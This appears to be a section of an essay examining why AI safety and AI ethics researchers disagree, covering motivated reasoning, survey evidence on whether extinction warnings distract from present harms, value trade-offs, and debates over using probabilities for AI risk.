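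Both sides would accept the state of humanity in 2100 as an answer to their dispute about extinction, but they disagree about what should count as evidence until then. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* describes much of the debate as a disagreement about how to reason under radical uncertainty. A commenter on the online post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* similarly thinks machine-learning researchers differ mainly in how far they trust abstract arguments without directly relevant data.

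### Group loyalty and motivated reasoning

People may also resist evidence because they would lose friends, status or a job by accepting it. According to Aumann, the psychologist Amos Tversky suggested that people disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. Kahneman similarly observed that scientists can explain away almost any unwelcome result.

Motivated reasoning and a low prior can look alike, because either can leave a person almost unmoved by a good argument. They differ in how the person treats evidence pointing the other way. Both people in the invented example multiplied their odds by four, though they started far apart. Someone protecting a belief would change their forecast readily after a welcome result but barely after an equally strong unwelcome one. Organisers could look for this by asking people in advance how much each of two opposite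 results would change their forecasts, then comparing the answers with the actual change when one of the results arrives.

Loyalty to a group is harder to isolate. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including a summary of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The passages differed in content as well as author, so this design can't separate the effect of an argument's strength from that of loyalty to the person making it. Giving everyone the same passage, but attributing it to different authors, would separate the two.

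The 2023 study gives a little evidence that loyalty isn't the whole explanation, because the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts weakened their own side's case. But the organisers had chosen collaborative people, who may be less loyal than most.

Each camp can accuse the other of bias. Safety researchers' careers may depend on fear of future AI, and ethics researchers' reputations may depend on dismissing that fear. Such bias might explain why someone holds a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

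### A question evidence can help answer

Evidence can help settle the factual parts of the dispute between safety and ethics researchers, but not the question of which harms matter more. One factual part is whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with survey experiments that used real news headlines rewritten by ChatGPT. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons and found no consistent sign of such distraction.

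The table shows how much headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The June experiment repeated the earlier measurements.

| What people rated | Scale | First result | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
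| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed the usual threshold. It is the only result in the table that favours the distraction theory, and it did not reappear in a larger sample, which suggests that it was due to chance. In every group of the June experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

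The experiments tested only a single reading, and their rating scales let people report high concern about every risk at once, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose among them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded, with appropriate caution, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

There is less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

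*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim about legislators into three questions: whether political leaders concentrate on future AI, whether talk of extinction caused this, and whether it took their attention away from present harms. The paper finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate concerns has stayed level or grown. This is useful evidence, but attention to present harms might have grown even more without the talk of extinction.

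Warnings of extinction have reached powerful institutions. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the 2023 statement on extinction, and that Yoshua Bengio later chaired a European Commission working group. This shows that the warnings have influence, but to show that they distract from present harms, researchers would need to find measures against those harms that lost time, money or votes because of the warnings.

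### Agreeing on every probability and still choosing differently

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people from 1% to 0.9%. The second would fix hospital software that overlooks poor patients, and would certainly prevent 4,000 deaths. Two advisers, Maya and Tom, accept all these figures.

Maya wants to save as many lives as possible on average. A tenth of a percentage point of 10 million is 10,000 lives, so she chooses the first programme. Tom thinks preventing the death of someone who has already suffered injustice should count three times as much. For him the hospital programme is worth 3 × 4,000, or 12,000, so he chooses it.

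Maya and Tom, the two advisers, already agree on the forecasts, so no forecast will change either one's mind. But a good conversation could show exactly where they differ. The programmes would rank equally if deaths among the overlooked patients counted 2.5 times as much as other deaths (10,000 ÷ 4,000). Maya and Tom need to discuss whether the right weight is above or below that.

The example also shows why arguments about extinction can seem overwhelming to one side and beside the point to the other. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, reducing its probability by the same tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. Tom would need a weight above 2,000 to keep his ranking, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks a government may never leave a known injustice in place for a small chance of a larger benefit would reject the whole calculation.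 That disagreement looks deep in Fogelin's sense, and he noted that differences in preferences can produce deep disagreements too.

Maya and Tom could still agree on a policy without agreeing on how much weight each aim deserves. They might split the budget, or find a third programme, such as independent audits, that serves both aims.

### Whether probabilities are the right common language

Most of the dialogues with good measurements asked people for probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call this "pseudo-quantification", which makes speculation look more precise than it is. They argue that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of rare or unique events far in the future unless the systems involved are purely physical.

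*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET policy brief (Lohn, 2026), makes the more technical objection that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one third, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But the chance could be anywhere from one in six, if the hidden sides are all blank, to four in six, if they all have stars.

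Lohn calls the one-sixth *Belief*, the strength of the evidence in favour, and the four-sixths *Plausibility*, what remains after subtracting the evidence against. He suggests that experts divide their judgement into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, adding up to one. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. This invented division reproduces the median forecasts with which the two groups began in 2023:

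| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

The two groups' probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 250, yet both see equally strong evidence for it. They disagree only about the case for safety and how much they don't know. The organisers should ask the sceptics why they feel so reassured, because a dialogue about whether AI is dangerous would not address this disagreement.

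Nobody asked the participants to divide their judgements this way, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest they did differ about the evidence for catastrophe. The example also depends on his rule for calculating the probability, which leaves ignorance out. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would turn the same figures into about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group.

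Lohn admits that his alternative still tries to quantify what nobody knows, and that different ways of combining experts' judgements can give strange results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each judgement is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard method gives about 4%. This is a weakness of the method, but it also shows that "15%" alone leaves unclear whether the other 85% is ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen.

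In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. She worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and co-wrote the report on the 2023 study. According to an automatically generated summary of her reply, the benefits include letting people check who forecasts AI progress accurately and complementing other tools such as scenario planning.

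The first benefit holds for questions that resolve soon, but is much weaker for extinction by 2100. Probabilities also help because two people who both call a risk "serious" may mean 1% and 30%, and they will discover that they disagree only by giving numbers. The two positions are also closer than they look, since Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities alongside his other questions, and he reports that the 2023 study's organisers now want to give more weight to alternative frameworks.

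Probabilities are most useful to safety and ethics researchers when they refer to specific events with deadlines. Organisers shouldn't require participants to give them as a condition of taking part, because an ethics researcher may have detailed evidence about how a welfare office harms people but no useful estimate of the chance of human extinction.

### Whether agreement is desirable

Agreement can make people less likely to find the truth. In the 2022 tournament, experts moved towards the superforecasters' view of computing costs and probably ended up further from the right answer. Feldman also points out that some people give in too easily, so two people may agree when they shouldn't.

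Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more joint work on shared problems but accept that connecting whole communities or worldviews may be undesirable. Separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. Suppose two research programmes each have an independent 30% chance of discovering a serious flaw in an AI system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Merging them would be worthwhile only if the combined programme had more than a 51% chance of finding the flaw.

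Dialogue may also favour the side with more money. That side can pay for the venue, send more people and choose the first question, and a researcher who hopes for a grant may soften an objection. One researcher has remarked on the safety groups' money and presence at IASEAI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one camp can use the other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing its own methods or priorities. Open confrontation has some value here because it can reveal whose evidence is taken seriously and how money affects the conclusions.

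But separation also has drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe researchers rediscovering ideas that the other field already has, and problems that nobody studies because they fall between the two fields. The two programmes in the example will both miss a flaw that appears only when a safety feature and a fairness feature interact. People who never meet their opponents may also believe caricatures of them, such as that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist or that every ethics researcher denies what AI can do. Officials who hear only these caricatures may make worse policy.

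*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, since regulation has to deal with both. It recommends a joined-up approach to avoid inefficient specialisation. This is persuasive for regulators, who write one set of rules for the same companies, but less so for researchers, who often need years of specialised work to discover anything.

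The problems caused by separation come mostly from missing information, which the camps can share without adopting the same research programme or beliefs. They could keep separate agendas and budgets and meet to work on problems neither can solve alone, such as safeguards that interfere with each other. Organisers could limit the influence of money by paying both camps equally, letting each choose half the questions, and printing dissenting opinions beside any joint text.
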